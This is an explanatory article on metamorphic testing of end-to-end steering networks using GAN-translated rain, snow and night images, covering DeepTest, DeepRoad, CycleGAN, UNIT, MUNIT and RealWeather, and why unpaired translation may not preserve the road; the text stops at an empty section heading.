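# Testing driving models with GAN-translated weather and lighting

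## What does a metamorphic test of a driving model check?

Metamorphic testing is used for software whose correct output is hard to determine. The tester runs the program on an input, changes the input in a known way, runs the program again and compares the two outputs. Since about 2017 researchers have applied the method to neural networks that drive cars. They take a camera image of a road in sunshine, make a rainy, snowy or night-time version of it, and feed both to the network. The road is the same in both images, so the steering should be roughly the same, and a large difference suggests that the network cannot handle the changed conditions. The first such tests added the weather with ordinary image filters, while later ones use generative networks that learn what rain or snow looks like from real images.

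### Steering models

Much of this work tests steering models, neural networks that take camera images and output a steering angle. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a well-known one from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It is a convolutional network (a type of neural network suited to images) trained to turn the raw pixels of one front-facing camera into steering commands. The human driver's steering angle was the only training signal, and nobody labelled lane markings or road edges.

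*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), a follow-up paper on NVIDIA's network PilotNet, describes the network's training data and structure. Each training example pairs a single video frame with the driver's steering command, written as 1/r, where r is the radius of the car's turn, so driving straight ahead is zero. PilotNet has nine layers: one that normalises the image, five convolutional layers meant to pick out features of the road, and three fully connected layers meant to act as the controller. Because the engineers train all of this together, there is no clear division between the part that perceives and the part that steers.

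A steering model is awkward to test because it outputs only one number per frame, with no intermediate results to check. Other driving systems are modular, with separate components for sensing, perception, planning and control, as *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains in a survey of 91 studies. In a modular system, a tester can check the perception component on its own, for example to see whether it detected a pedestrian.

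A car can behave dangerously even when no part is broken and the software has no conventional fault. The causes listed in ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) include an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to diverse environmental conditions. The standard specifically mentions machine learning as an area where these causes are relevant. Safety engineers therefore look for triggering conditions, the specific circumstances that set off such a weakness, so they can improve the system or restrict its use.

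Such restrictions belong to the system's operational design domain, which ISO defines as the specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function. One example in a standards glossary, Standardland's *ODD*, is a vehicle that operates only within a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. If that vehicle failed a night-time test, the failure would be a reason to keep the daylight restriction, not a defect in the vehicle.

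### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues use "test oracle problem" to mean the difficulty of telling correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input.

The human driver's action at the moment a frame was recorded serves as a rough oracle for that frame, but a new image has no oracle because nobody drove through it. People could label new images by hand, but this is slow, and the cost grows with every road and every kind of weather. Writing rules for the correct steering angle is no easier. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) point out that a detailed specification would essentially mean recreating the logic of a human driver. They also note that an image usually has no single correct angle, since a car can safely tolerate small variations.

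### From sine to steering

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method for ordinary programs. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, checking that a route is the shortest is about as hard as finding it. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester swaps the start and the destination and runs the program again. Chen and colleagues planted a bug in such a program, which then returned a distance of 34 for a trip from c to a. They exposed the bug by running the trip backwards, together with its two legs through an intermediate point b, without needing to know the true distance.

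A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation: it states how the output should change, or not change, when the input changes in a known way. In 2018 Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *DeepRoad*, the paper that brought generative networks into this kind of test, explained the idea with the sine function. Sine repeats every 2π, so

sin(x + 2π) = sin(x).

A tester who knows that sin(π/2) is 1 can use the relation sin(x) = sin(x + 2π) to add a second test, checking that the program also returns 1 at 2.5π. The relation is just as useful when the tester knows no correct values. The tester can run the program at 0.7 and at 0.7 + 2π. If the answers differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong, though the relation doesn't show which.

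Agreement with the relation proves much less, because a broken program that returns 0 for every input also satisfies it. That program even satisfies sin(−x) = −sin(x), the other relation that Zhang and colleagues give for sine.

For driving, write f for the steering model, x for the original frame and τ(x) for the same frame after translation into other weather. The relation is

f(τ(x)) = f(x).

The test assumes that the right steering angle does not depend on the weather, which is open to dispute. Even if the assumption holds, the warning from the sine example applies. A model that outputs 0° for every image would pass every weather test but could not follow a bend. The test checks only whether a model's output stays consistent when the weather changes, so its accuracy must be measured separately.

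### The error bound and the violation count

Nobody applies the equation literally. A steering model outputs a continuous number, and altering thousands of pixels will nearly always move that number a little. A shift of a tenth of a degree is harmless, and a tester who counted it would report almost every frame as a failure. Testers therefore set an error bound, ε, the difference between two steering angles that they tolerate. A pair of images is a violation if the two outputs differ by more than that. Over a set of n frames, the number of violations is

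V(ε) = Σᵢ 1[ |f(xᵢ) − f(τ(xᵢ))| > ε ],  for i = 1, …, n,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This is the count that Zhang and colleagues use, under the name "inconsistent behaviours".

This example has five frames and invented steering angles, negative to the left and positive to the right. The last column, which the formula does not use, gives the human driver's angle when the camera recorded the frame.

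| Frame | Output, sunny original | Output, rainy version | Difference | Human driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0° | 3° | 3° | 1° |
| 2 | −4° | 8° | 12° | 7° |
| 3 | 10° | −15° | 25° | 11° |
| 4 | 2° | 4° | 2° | 20° |
| 5 | −12° | 6° | 18° | −11° |

At a bound of 10°, violations occur in frames 2, 3 and 5, or 60% of frames. At 20°, the only violation is in frame 3, or 20% of frames. The failure rate for the same model and images therefore depends on the bound the tester chooses.

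The last column also shows where the violation count can mislead. Frame 2 is a violation at 10°, but the model steered more accurately in the rain. The driver steered 7°, and the model was off by 1° in the rain and 11° in the sunshine. In frame 4, the two outputs agree closely, but both are badly wrong.

### DeepTest and its painted weather

DeepTest, the tool that Tian and colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in 2018, handles the tolerance differently. They compare the output on the changed image with the human driver's angle for the original frame, and they accept it if

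(human angle − output on changed image)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images and λ is a number that the tester picks. A small λ produces many false alarms, and a large one lets real errors through.

In the five-frame example, the MSE on the sunny frames is 89.6. With λ = 2, the rule allows a squared error of up to 179.2, or about 13.4° from the driver's angle. This again gives three violations, but in frames 3, 4 and 5. Frame 2 no longer counts because its rainy output was nearly right, and frame 4 now counts because its rainy output was wrong. This is arguably the better test of correctness, though it works only where a human angle exists. Oddly, a model that drives badly in sunshine gets a looser limit in the rain because its MSE is larger.

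Tian and colleagues tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three models that had placed well in a public Udacity competition. They altered recorded frames in nine ways, including changes in brightness and contrast, small rotations, blurring, fog and rain. They created the fog and rain by combining Adobe Photoshop filters. They also searched for combinations of changes that activated as many of a network's neurons as possible, on the theory that this would test more of its behaviour.

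The relation does not suit every change. If a tester rotates an image by 30°, the correct steering angle may well be different. For the simple changes, Tian and colleagues therefore counted errors only where the model's average error stayed close to its original level. They did not apply this filter to fog and rain, reasoning that these should not change the model's output.

With λ = 5 they reported 6,339 errors in total, of which 4,448 came from fog and 741 from rain. The choice of λ matters a great deal here as well. Between λ = 1 and λ = 10 the rain errors fell from 6,133 to 63, while the fog errors fell only from 9,018 to 2,801. The models also had very different weak spots:

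| Errors at λ = 5 | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |

Rambo accounts for more than nine tenths of the fog errors. The rule itself may explain some of the gap between models, since Rambo's MSE in these tests was half of Epoch's (0.05 against 0.10) and its limit was correspondingly tighter. But that can hardly explain a thirtyfold difference. Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms, 57 of them in fog or rain. They describe this check as subjective and approximate.

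They also retrained Epoch with some of the foggy and rainy images added to its training data. Its MSE fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on held-out foggy images and from 0.13 to 0.07 on held-out rainy ones. The held-out images were made with the same Photoshop filters as the training images, so it is unknown how much of the improvement would carry over to real fog and rain.

In *DeepRoad*, Zhang and colleagues objected that DeepTest's fog looks like a dimmed photograph with a smoke texture mixed in, whereas real fog thickens with distance. They also objected that its rain is a set of lines drawn over a dry scene, when real rain wets the lens or windscreen and tends to blur the whole image. If a model fails on such a picture, the tester cannot tell whether the model or the picture is at fault. Simple filters also cannot produce snow, because snow changes the texture of the road, the verge and the trees.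 Tian and colleagues had already acknowledged in *DeepTest* that their pictures might not be exactly reproducible in reality, and they expected better image processing to narrow the gap.

Zhang and colleagues made the pictures with a generative adversarial network (GAN) instead of filters. In a GAN, one network, the generator, learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. The relation and the counting stayed simple.

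### Model-level and system-level testing

DeepTest and DeepRoad both use model-level, or offline, testing. The tester feeds recorded or generated frames to a network and reads its outputs, which don't control a car. In system-level, or closed-loop, testing, the model drives a simulated or physical car, so each output affects the next image.

Suppose a model steers 12° too far to the left on one rainy frame. In a model-level test, the next frame comes from the original recording, in which a human kept the car in its lane, so the mistake has no consequences. In a system-level test, the car starts to drift, so the next image shows the road from a slightly different position. The model may correct itself within a few frames, or it may do worse from the unfamiliar viewpoint and leave the road. The violation count from a model-level test doesn't show which would happen.

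Testers can use metamorphic relations at either level. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes, among other uses, a simulation framework that tests autonomous drones under varied geometric and environmental conditions.

In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) connected the two levels by testing whether violations on single frames give warning of crashes. They used a model with the architecture of NVIDIA's 2016 system and crash cases from Udacity's driving simulator. They altered the images with Stable Diffusion XL, a newer kind of image generator, and required both the original and the altered image to lie within the operational design domain. One of their relations adds snow without changing the lane's direction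 and requires the model's output to stay within a set margin.

Violations of the snow relation flagged 141 of 196 crashes, against 44 for DeepRoad's method in the same comparison. The reported precision, the share of alarms that preceded a real crash, was 0.66 against 0.15. Most of the gap in precision arises because the snow relation was tested on far fewer cases without a crash. It raised a false alarm in 15% of 480 such cases, while DeepRoad's method raised one in 6% of 3,901. At a 15% rate, 3,901 cases would produce about 585 false alarms, and the snow relation's precision would drop to roughly 0.19. It would still catch about three times as many crashes as DeepRoad's method, but with more than twice as many false alarms.

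## How does a translation network turn a sunny frame into rain, snow or night, and what does its training not guarantee?

The relation f(τ(x)) = f(x) makes sense only if the translated image τ(x) still shows the same road as the original frame x. DeepTest's filters almost certainly met this condition, because adding fog or rain streaks leaves every lane marking where it was. A generative network instead redraws the whole frame, so the road in the output depends on what the network has learned, and most training methods check only indirectly that it is still the same road.

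### Training without matching pairs

The most direct way to teach a network to add snow would be with pairs of photographs taken from the same spot, one in sunshine and one in snow. Engineers could then compare the network's output with the real snowy photograph, pixel by pixel. Nobody has such pairs for ordinary traffic, because by the time it snows, the cars and pedestrians have moved on, and a moving camera never returns to exactly the same position.

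Developers therefore use unpaired translation, in which a network learns from two image collections with no matching scenes. Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017), in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*, used 86,165 sunny or daytime, 28,915 rainy, 36,280 night-time, 6,838 summer and 6,044 snowy frames. The frames came from driving videos recorded on different days and in different cities.

Without pairs, there is no correct snowy image to compare an output with, but it is still possible to compare the outputs as a group with the real snowy images as a group. GANs do this. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced them with a generator G that turns random numbers z into an image and a discriminator D that outputs the probability that an image is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

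average of log D(y) over real images y + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images.

Training alternates between adjusting D to raise this quantity and adjusting G to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for any given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(y) = p_real(y) / (p_real(y) + p_gen(y)),

where p_real(y) and p_gen(y) measure how common the image y is among the real and the generated images. If the generator makes one kind of image too often, D falls below ½ for that kind, and training pushes the generator to make fewer of them. The optimum comes only when the generated images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, and D is then ½ everywhere. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, so it describes the target of the training and not what a real network will reach.

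To add snow, the generator takes a sunny frame as input. The discriminator receives generated images and real snowy ones, but not the sunny originals, so it cannot penalise the generator for turning a photograph of one street into a convincing snowy image of another.

### CycleGAN

Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, added a check that does involve the original. Their system, CycleGAN, trains two generators together: G, which turns sun into snow, and B, which turns snow back into sun. Each has its own discriminator. During training, a sunny frame x goes through G and then through B, and any difference between the result and x counts as an error. Snowy frames y make the same round trip in the other direction. The cycle-consistency loss is

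average of |B(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(B(y)) − y|,

where the bars stand for the absolute pixel differences between two images. Zhu and colleagues gave this loss ten times the weight of the adversarial losses. The idea resembles checking an English sentence's French translation by translating it back into English.

An experiment in the CycleGAN paper shows why the adversarial loss is not enough by itself. Networks were trained to turn street photographs into label maps, which mark each pixel as road, car, building or another class. With the adversarial loss alone, the network produced the same label map for every photograph. That map still got 53% of pixels right, presumably because street photographs are laid out so similarly. Adding the cycle loss, as the full CycleGAN does, helped but closed only part of the gap to paired training. CycleGAN got 58% of pixels right, and pix2pix, which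 trains on matching pairs, got 85%. On a stricter measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight, the adversarial loss alone scored 0.07, CycleGAN 0.16 and pix2pix 0.32.

### UNIT

Liu and colleagues' network, UNIT, approaches the problem through a shared description of the scene. It has an encoder and a generator for each kind of weather. The encoder E₁ turns a sunny frame into a latent code, a compact set of numbers, and the generator G₁ turns such a code into a sunny frame. E₂ and G₂ do the same for snow. Liu and colleagues assume that two images of the same scene, one sunny and one snowy, should have the same code. If they do, translation only requires encoding with one network and decoding with the other:

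x₂ = G₂(E₁(x₁)).

Zhang and colleagues used UNIT in this way for DeepRoad. Its training combines three kinds of loss:

- The reconstruction loss compares a sunny frame with G₁(E₁(x₁)), the result of encoding and decoding it without changing the weather. UNIT adds random noise to the code before decoding, and a further term keeps the codes for both kinds of weather close to the same bell-shaped distribution. Snowy frames get the same treatment.
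- The adversarial loss uses one discriminator for each kind of weather to compare translated images with real ones.
- The cycle loss compares x₁ with G₁(E₂(G₂(E₁(x₁)))), the frame after a trip to snow and back.

To encourage a shared code, the two encoders use the same weights in their last layers, and the two generators use the same weights in their first layers. The shared layers are supposed to handle facts such as "car in front, trees in back", while the separate layers handle how a tree looks in each kind of weather. *GANtruth* (2018), a paper on translating driving images, says this sharing helps preserve the code's meaning across the two domains. But Liu and colleagues write that shared weights alone do not guarantee a common code, and that one code could still decode into two unrelated images. They rely on adversarial training to fix both problems.

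They also measured how much the cycle loss and the shared weights each contribute, using satellite photographs and maps of the same places. The pairings were used only for scoring, not for training. A pixel counted as correct if its colour was within 16 levels of the true map. UNIT got 60.0% of pixels right, against 56.8% without the cycle loss and 56.9% without the shared weights, a change that makes UNIT something like CycleGAN. The two constraints together worked better than either alone, but only by about three percentage points, and 40% of pixels were still wrong.

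### Why UNIT gives one snowy image and MUNIT gives many

A winter road may have a dusting of snow or deep drifts, under a bright or grey sky. UNIT in effect produces only one version per frame, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. The code comes from a sunny frame, which doesn't show how much snow there should be. *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports that adding noise to the code does not solve the problem, because networks usually learn to ignore the noise.

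Huang and colleagues also proved that strict cycle consistency allows each frame only one translation. Suppose a sunny frame x could become either a road with light snow or one with heavy snow. Both snowy images would have to translate back to x. But translating x to snow again must also recover the snowy image it came from, so x would have to produce the light version every time and the heavy version every time, which is impossible.

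Their own network, MUNIT, splits the code in two. The content code c holds the spatial structure of the scene, and the style vector s is a list of numbers that sets how the structure looks. To translate a sunny frame, MUNIT extracts its content c₁, discards its sunny style, picks a snowy style s₂ at random and decodes the combination:

x₂ = G₂(c₁, s₂).

A different s₂ gives the same road in different snow. The reconstruction losses keep content and style separate by training MUNIT to rebuild a frame from its own content and style, and to recover both c₁ and s₂ from a translated image. If the generator ignored s₂, every style would produce the same image and s₂ would be impossible to recover, so the recovery loss makes the generator use it. An adversarial loss again compares the translated images with real ones. The cycle requirement is weaker than CycleGAN's because a translated frame must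 return to the original only when it is translated back with the original's own style.

The way MUNIT applies a style also limits what the style can change. Inside the generator, the content passes through many channels, each a grid of numbers covering the image. The style vector sets a scale γ and a shift β for each channel, and the generator replaces every value z in the channel with

γ × (z − μ)/σ + β,

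where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. Take a channel with the values 2, 4 and 6 at three places in the image. With γ = 3 and β = 10 they become about 6.3, 10 and 13.7. All the values have changed, but the place with the highest value still has the highest. A style vector can therefore brighten or strengthen a feature everywhere, but it has no direct way to order a snowdrift at the left-hand kerb. Later layers can still turn these values into different shapes, so this is a tendency and not a guarantee.

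Li, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions*, built their testing tool TACTIC on MUNIT. They combine one style vector with the content of many frames to give them all the same weather, and can then search for the style that causes the most errors. The numbers in a style vector have no labels, and one vector may mix the light, the amount of rain and the pattern of clouds, so a tester has to look at the translated frames to see what weather it produces.

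### A network that swaps straight roads and bends

Suppose the sunny and snowy collections each show 50 straight roads and 50 left bends. A faithful network adds snow and keeps the road unchanged. Another network adds snow but also turns straight roads into left bends and left bends into straight roads, and the network that translates the images back to sunny reverses the swap.

| Sunny original | Faithful network | Swapping network | Swapping network, after the return trip |
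| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 straight roads | 50 straight roads in snow | 50 left bends in snow | The 50 original straight roads |
| 50 left bends | 50 left bends in snow | 50 straight roads in snow | The 50 original left bends |

The swapping network meets every objective in CycleGAN's training. Half its outputs show straight roads and half show left bends, as in the real snowy images, so the discriminator cannot distinguish them from real ones. Translating each output back also recovers the original frame, so the cycle loss is zero.

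UNIT's losses also allow the swap. G₁ could decode a code as a straight sunny road while G₂ decodes the same code as a snowy left bend. As long as E₂ encodes snowy left bends with that code, all the reconstructions are correct. MUNIT's losses allow the swap too. They require the content code to have the same distribution in both kinds of weather and to be recoverable, but despite the code's name, they don't require it to describe the same structure in both.

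A swap between two groups is only one of many possibilities. Ten sunny frames and ten snowy ones can be matched one to one in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. Each matching gives the right set of snowy images and has a reverse network that undoes it exactly. The cycle loss rules out matchings that send two frames to the same image, but it does not distinguish between the 3.6 million one-to-one matchings. Zhu and colleagues describe this problem for the adversarial loss, and Liu and colleagues note more generally that two separate collections never determine how their members pair up.

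Unequal proportions of straight roads and bends help a little. If both collections had 80 straight roads and 20 bends, a complete swap would produce 20 straight roads and 80 bends, which the discriminator would detect. But a network could turn the 20 bends into straight roads and 20 of the straight roads into bends, leaving the other 60 unchanged, and the totals would still match.

CycleGAN has made mix-ups of this general kind. When Zhu and colleagues used it to translate photographs into label maps, it sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. When they used it to turn Monet's paintings into photographs, it often made daytime scenes into sunsets. They explain that this change may satisfy both losses equally well.

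A swap would make a steering test unreliable. Suppose the bends require 15° of steering to the left and the error bound is 10°. A perfect steering model would output 0° on a straight sunny road and −15° on its "snowy version", which now shows a bend. Both answers are correct, but they differ by more than 10°, so the pair counts as a violation, as would every other pair in the set. The test could also miss real errors. A model that cannot make out bends in snow and drives straight ahead would pass on every frame that was originally straight.

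### Collections with different proportions

In the swap example, the faithful network was among the best solutions, but it no longer is if the two collections contain different mixtures of roads. Suppose the sunny collection still has 50 straight roads and 50 bends, but the snowy collection, filmed mostly on a motorway, has 80 straight roads and 20 bends.

A faithful translation of the 100 sunny frames would contain 50 bends, while the real snowy collection has 20. By Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, the best discriminator gives a snowy bend a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29 of being real and a straight snowy road 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62. Training therefore pushes the generator towards straight roads even if its snow is perfect. To match the collection, the generator has to straighten 30 of the 50 bends. A perfect steering model would then show 30 violations in 100 frames, all caused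 by the translation.

MUNIT depends on the same condition. Huang and colleagues assume that the two collections have the same distribution of content and differ only in style. They prove that once training reaches its optimum, the content codes have identical distributions in both kinds of weather. If half the sunny roads bend but only a fifth of the snowy ones do, content codes with identical distributions cannot record every bend accurately.

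Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested this effect by translating brain scans from one type of MRI image (Flair) into another (T1). Half of the source images showed a tumour. They varied the share of target images with tumours from 0% to 100% in eleven steps and trained a separate CycleGAN for each. They then translated 300 scans held out from training and used an image classifier to count the tumours in the results.

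The more tumours the target collection contained, the more the CycleGANs produced. They removed tumours from patients' scans when the target collection had none, and added them to scans of healthy brains when every target scan showed one. A network trained on matching pairs to minimise the pixel difference, with no discriminator, was much less sensitive to the share of tumours in its training data, and failed badly only when there were none.

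The classifier was right only about 80% of the time, so individual counts are rough, but random errors are unlikely to produce a steady rise across eleven networks. Cohen and colleagues call the extreme cases a caricature, and they don't object to using translated images as extra training data. They warn against using them where someone will interpret the content as real. A metamorphic test carries this risk because it assumes the translated image shows the same road.

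Collections of driving images can differ in content without anyone intending it. Liu and colleagues took their frames from different cities, and the snow in DeepRoad came from YouTube videos. Snowy footage may well contain fewer pedestrians, cyclists and visible lane markings than sunny footage. Some of these differences are part of winter, and a tester may want them in the image. But the training losses do not distinguish between a lane marking that disappears because snow would cover it and a parked car that disappears because the snowy videos happened to come from an empty road.

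### Details hidden in the image

The cycle loss does not guarantee that bends stay bends. If the generator turns 30 bends into straight snowy roads, the return network has to turn exactly those 30 back into bends. The straightened roads look like any other straight road, but in practice the generator can leave a faint mark in the image that the return network uses to restore the bend.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found such marks in a CycleGAN they had trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots, but the roof was plain grey on the generated map. When the network turned the map back into a photograph, the dots reappeared in exactly the right places. Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast and found a fine pattern in areas that had looked empty.

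They then added random noise to the maps to see how fragile the pattern was. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, changed the reconstructed photographs almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varies slowly across the image, did little harm. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the faint, fine-grained pattern, not in the visible map.

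Chu and colleagues explain this by the difference in detail between the two kinds of image. Many photographs, with different roofs and trees, fit the same map, so a map without hidden data cannot contain enough information to restore the original photograph. The cycle loss still penalizes the network for failing to restore it, and the network can reduce that loss by hiding the details in the map. Snow and darkness also remove detail, such as lane markings or the verge, that may not be visible in the translated frame. Training should therefore favor hiding details in weather translation too, though probably less strongly, because a snowy photograph retains far more of the scene than a map does.

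This weakens the cycle loss as evidence that a translation is faithful. The network can reconstruct a frame perfectly even when the snowy version has lost a car, provided that the snowy version contains a hidden record of the car. That hidden pattern may also change the driving model's output directly. Neural networks can react strongly to small changes that people cannot see, and a steering model trained on real frames was not trained on this kind of pattern. Chu and colleagues did not test a driving model, so this remains a possibility. A tester could check it easily by compressing or slightly blurring both images of a violating pair and running the model again. If the violation disappears, the weather was probably not its cause.

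Chu and colleagues suggested giving the network a separate place to store the missing details, such as a fourth channel in addition to red, green and blue, so that it doesn't have to encode them in the visible picture. MUNIT has something similar for appearance, because it uses the original frame's style vector when translating a frame back, but it has no separate place to store an object that the translation removes.

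### Why many translations are faithful anyway

Zhu and colleagues report that CycleGAN often succeeds on tasks that involve colour and texture, including changing summer to winter, even though millions of wrong mappings also satisfy the losses. Other factors besides the losses influence what a network learns, and some of them favour faithful mappings.

One of them is the design of the generator. CycleGAN's generator shrinks the image only slightly, processes it and enlarges it again, so each part of the output depends mainly on the same part of the input. Such a network can recolour a road more easily than move it. When Zhu and colleagues tried to turn dogs into cats, the network barely changed the picture. They count this as a failure and suspect that the architecture is responsible. This limitation is useful for weather tests, because a generator that cannot reshape a dog will also have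 trouble turning a left bend into a straight road.

CycleGAN's discriminator has a similar bias. It evaluates overlapping patches of 70 × 70 pixels, each covering about 7% of a 256 × 256 image. Such a patch contains plenty of snow texture but may not contain enough road to show whether it bends, so the discriminator puts less pressure on the generator to match the overall mix of roads. MUNIT has less of this protection because its discriminators work at several scales, which Huang and colleagues chose so that the generator would get both the global structure and the details of an image right.

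These biases preserve the course of the road better than they preserve small details. Removing a lane marking, a distant car or a traffic sign requires only a local change of colour and texture, the kind of change these networks make most easily. Tumours on a brain scan are also local, which may be why Cohen and colleagues could make them appear and disappear. The networks therefore probably rarely turn a straight road into a bend or a bend into a straight road, but lost or invented details are a realistic worry, and a missing lane marking can greatly affect a steering model. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) lists omitted and hallucinated features among the known faults of translation networks, along with colours that bleed from one object into another.

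Developers can also add losses that favour faithful translation, such as the identity loss, which penalises the sun-to-snow generator for changing a real image that already has snow. Zhu and colleagues used it to stop CycleGAN from changing the colours of paintings. It would also discourage the generator from swapping layouts, because the generator would have to turn a sunny straight road into a snowy bend but leave a snowy straight road alone. A large enough network could still learn to treat the same layout differently depending on the weather, so the loss does not rule out a swap. It may also be a disadvantage for night scenes, because it favours keeping colours when most of them should change.

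Other losses compare the content of the original and translated images directly. Huang and colleagues mention earlier methods that preserve pixel values, the edges between light and dark areas, or the class of the object shown. For large images, they compare features that a separate, pretrained network extracts from the two images, after removing much of the information about overall appearance. It is difficult to choose a comparison that ignores only the weather. If it is too strict, the translation network can't add snow to the road, and if it is too loose, the network can erase the lane markings. Zhu and colleagues expected that resolving some ambiguities, such as the one between trees and buildings, might require at least a little labelled data.

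### Making the missing pairs

Newer systems generate the pairs that nobody could photograph. *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for whole videos. Its system adapts a large pretrained model of driving video rather than using a GAN. The model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a video, guided by the input video and a text description of the weather.

Ning and colleagues start with real videos of rain, snow and fog, and make an artificial clear-weather version of each. An image editor removes the weather from the first frame, and a video model carries the clear look through the following frames, guided by the edges, depths and objects in the original. The system then learns to turn the artificial clear video back into the real one. It therefore learns its rain and snow from real footage, and any faults are in the artificial videos it takes as input.

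The clear videos made by the image editor lack effects such as glare and motion blur, so a system trained only on them performs poorly on real sunny footage. Ning and colleagues add two stages to improve the inputs. They first use the system to add bad weather to real clear videos, and train it to recover the originals. They then use it to remove the weather from the real bad-weather videos, which gives more realistic clear versions than the image editor did. They replace the old inputs with these versions and train the system once more to add weather. Training uses 4,000 pairs in the initial stage, 1,000 for learning to remove weather and 3,000 improved pairs in the final stage.

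Pairs remove the ambiguity behind the swap example. The correct output for each clear video is the bad-weather video it was made from, so a system that turned straight roads into bends would be wrong on every pair. Nor would it be rewarded for such changes when the two collections have different proportions of straight and curved roads. But the system can learn mistakes from the process that makes the pairs. If the clear version of a rainy video has lost a pedestrian, the system learns to add a pedestrian along with the rain.

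Ning and colleagues therefore add a final training stage that rewards the system for preserving lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles. A separate network outlines these objects in the input and the output, and the reward is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Bad weather makes the outlines unreliable, because rain can hide a lane marking that is still there, so the reward stage runs without a weather description, which leaves the weather mostly unchanged. This stage alternates with ordinary training so that the system keeps its ability to add snow.

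The average overlap rose clearly, from 0.54 to 0.69, but the training optimised this same measure, which covers only three kinds of object. A traffic sign or a kerb could still change without affecting the reward.

Ning and colleagues compared the finished RealWeather system with five others on 100 clear videos, each translated into rain, snow and fog. An AI model that evaluates images and video rated the realism of the results from 1 to 5. RealWeather came first with 4.99, ahead of AutoAWG, a system guided by the geometry of the scene, with 4.82. RealWeather scored 0.04 and AutoAWG 0.03 on a separate measure of how much the scene's structure had changed, where lower is better. A general video editor had the lowest score, 0.01, but got only 2.24 for realism. Ning and colleagues reasonably point out that a system can preserve a scene by hardly changing it, but this does not explain AutoAWG's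 result, which was nearly as realistic as RealWeather's and preserved the scene's structure slightly better.

Testers who use RealWeather describe the weather in words and cannot specify where snow should lie or whether it should cover the lane markings. RealWeather's training covered rain, snow and fog, and Ning and colleagues show only examples for night scenes. On eight high-end NVIDIA processors, it produces about 2.5 frames per second, so one minute of video at 25 frames per second takes about ten minutes.

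## What did DeepRoad do, and what do its counts show?

DeepRoad, which Zhang and colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in September 2018, consists of two separate tools. One uses UNIT to translate sunny frames into snow or rain and counts violations of the relation f(τ(x)) = f(x). The other would run in the car, compare camera images with the training images, and not steer on those that differ too much. Zhang and colleagues' February 2018 preprint had only the translation test, with the same violation counts.

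### The Udacity recordings and models

The sunny frames and the steering models came from a public competition run by Udacity, an online education company that wanted to create an open-source self-driving car. Udacity released videos from a car's cameras together with the human driver's steering angles, and entrants had to predict the angles from the images. Udacity scored entries by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE that DeepTest uses.

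*Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019) describes the training data as five drives totalling about 28 minutes. The drives include direct sunlight, shadows, tight bends on a two-lane road and traffic on a divided highway, but the paper mentions no rain or snow. Zhang and colleagues list the weather in all their Udacity data as sunshine. A model trained only on these recordings would therefore be tested on snow without having been trained on it.

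For the test, Zhang and colleagues chose two sunny episodes of highway driving, of 15,212 and 5,614 frames. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) gives a rate of 20 frames per second. At that rate, the shorter episode lasts less than five minutes.

They tested three models whose trained versions were public:

- Chauffeur uses a convolutional network to extract features from each image. A recurrent network, which carries information from one input to the next, then works out the steering angle from 100 consecutive images, or five seconds of driving.
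- Autumn first computes the optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. A convolutional network turns this into a steering angle.
- Rwightman's design was not public, so Zhang and colleagues treated it as a black box.

Autumn and Chauffeur are both accurate in sunshine. Ul Haq and colleagues found average errors of 0.034 for Autumn and 0.055 for Chauffeur on the 5,614 frames, on a scale from −1 to 1. If 1 means 25°, these errors are about 0.9° and 1.4°. Ul Haq and colleagues took this interpretation from Tian and colleagues and could find no explicit statement of the unit.

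### Snow and rain from two videos

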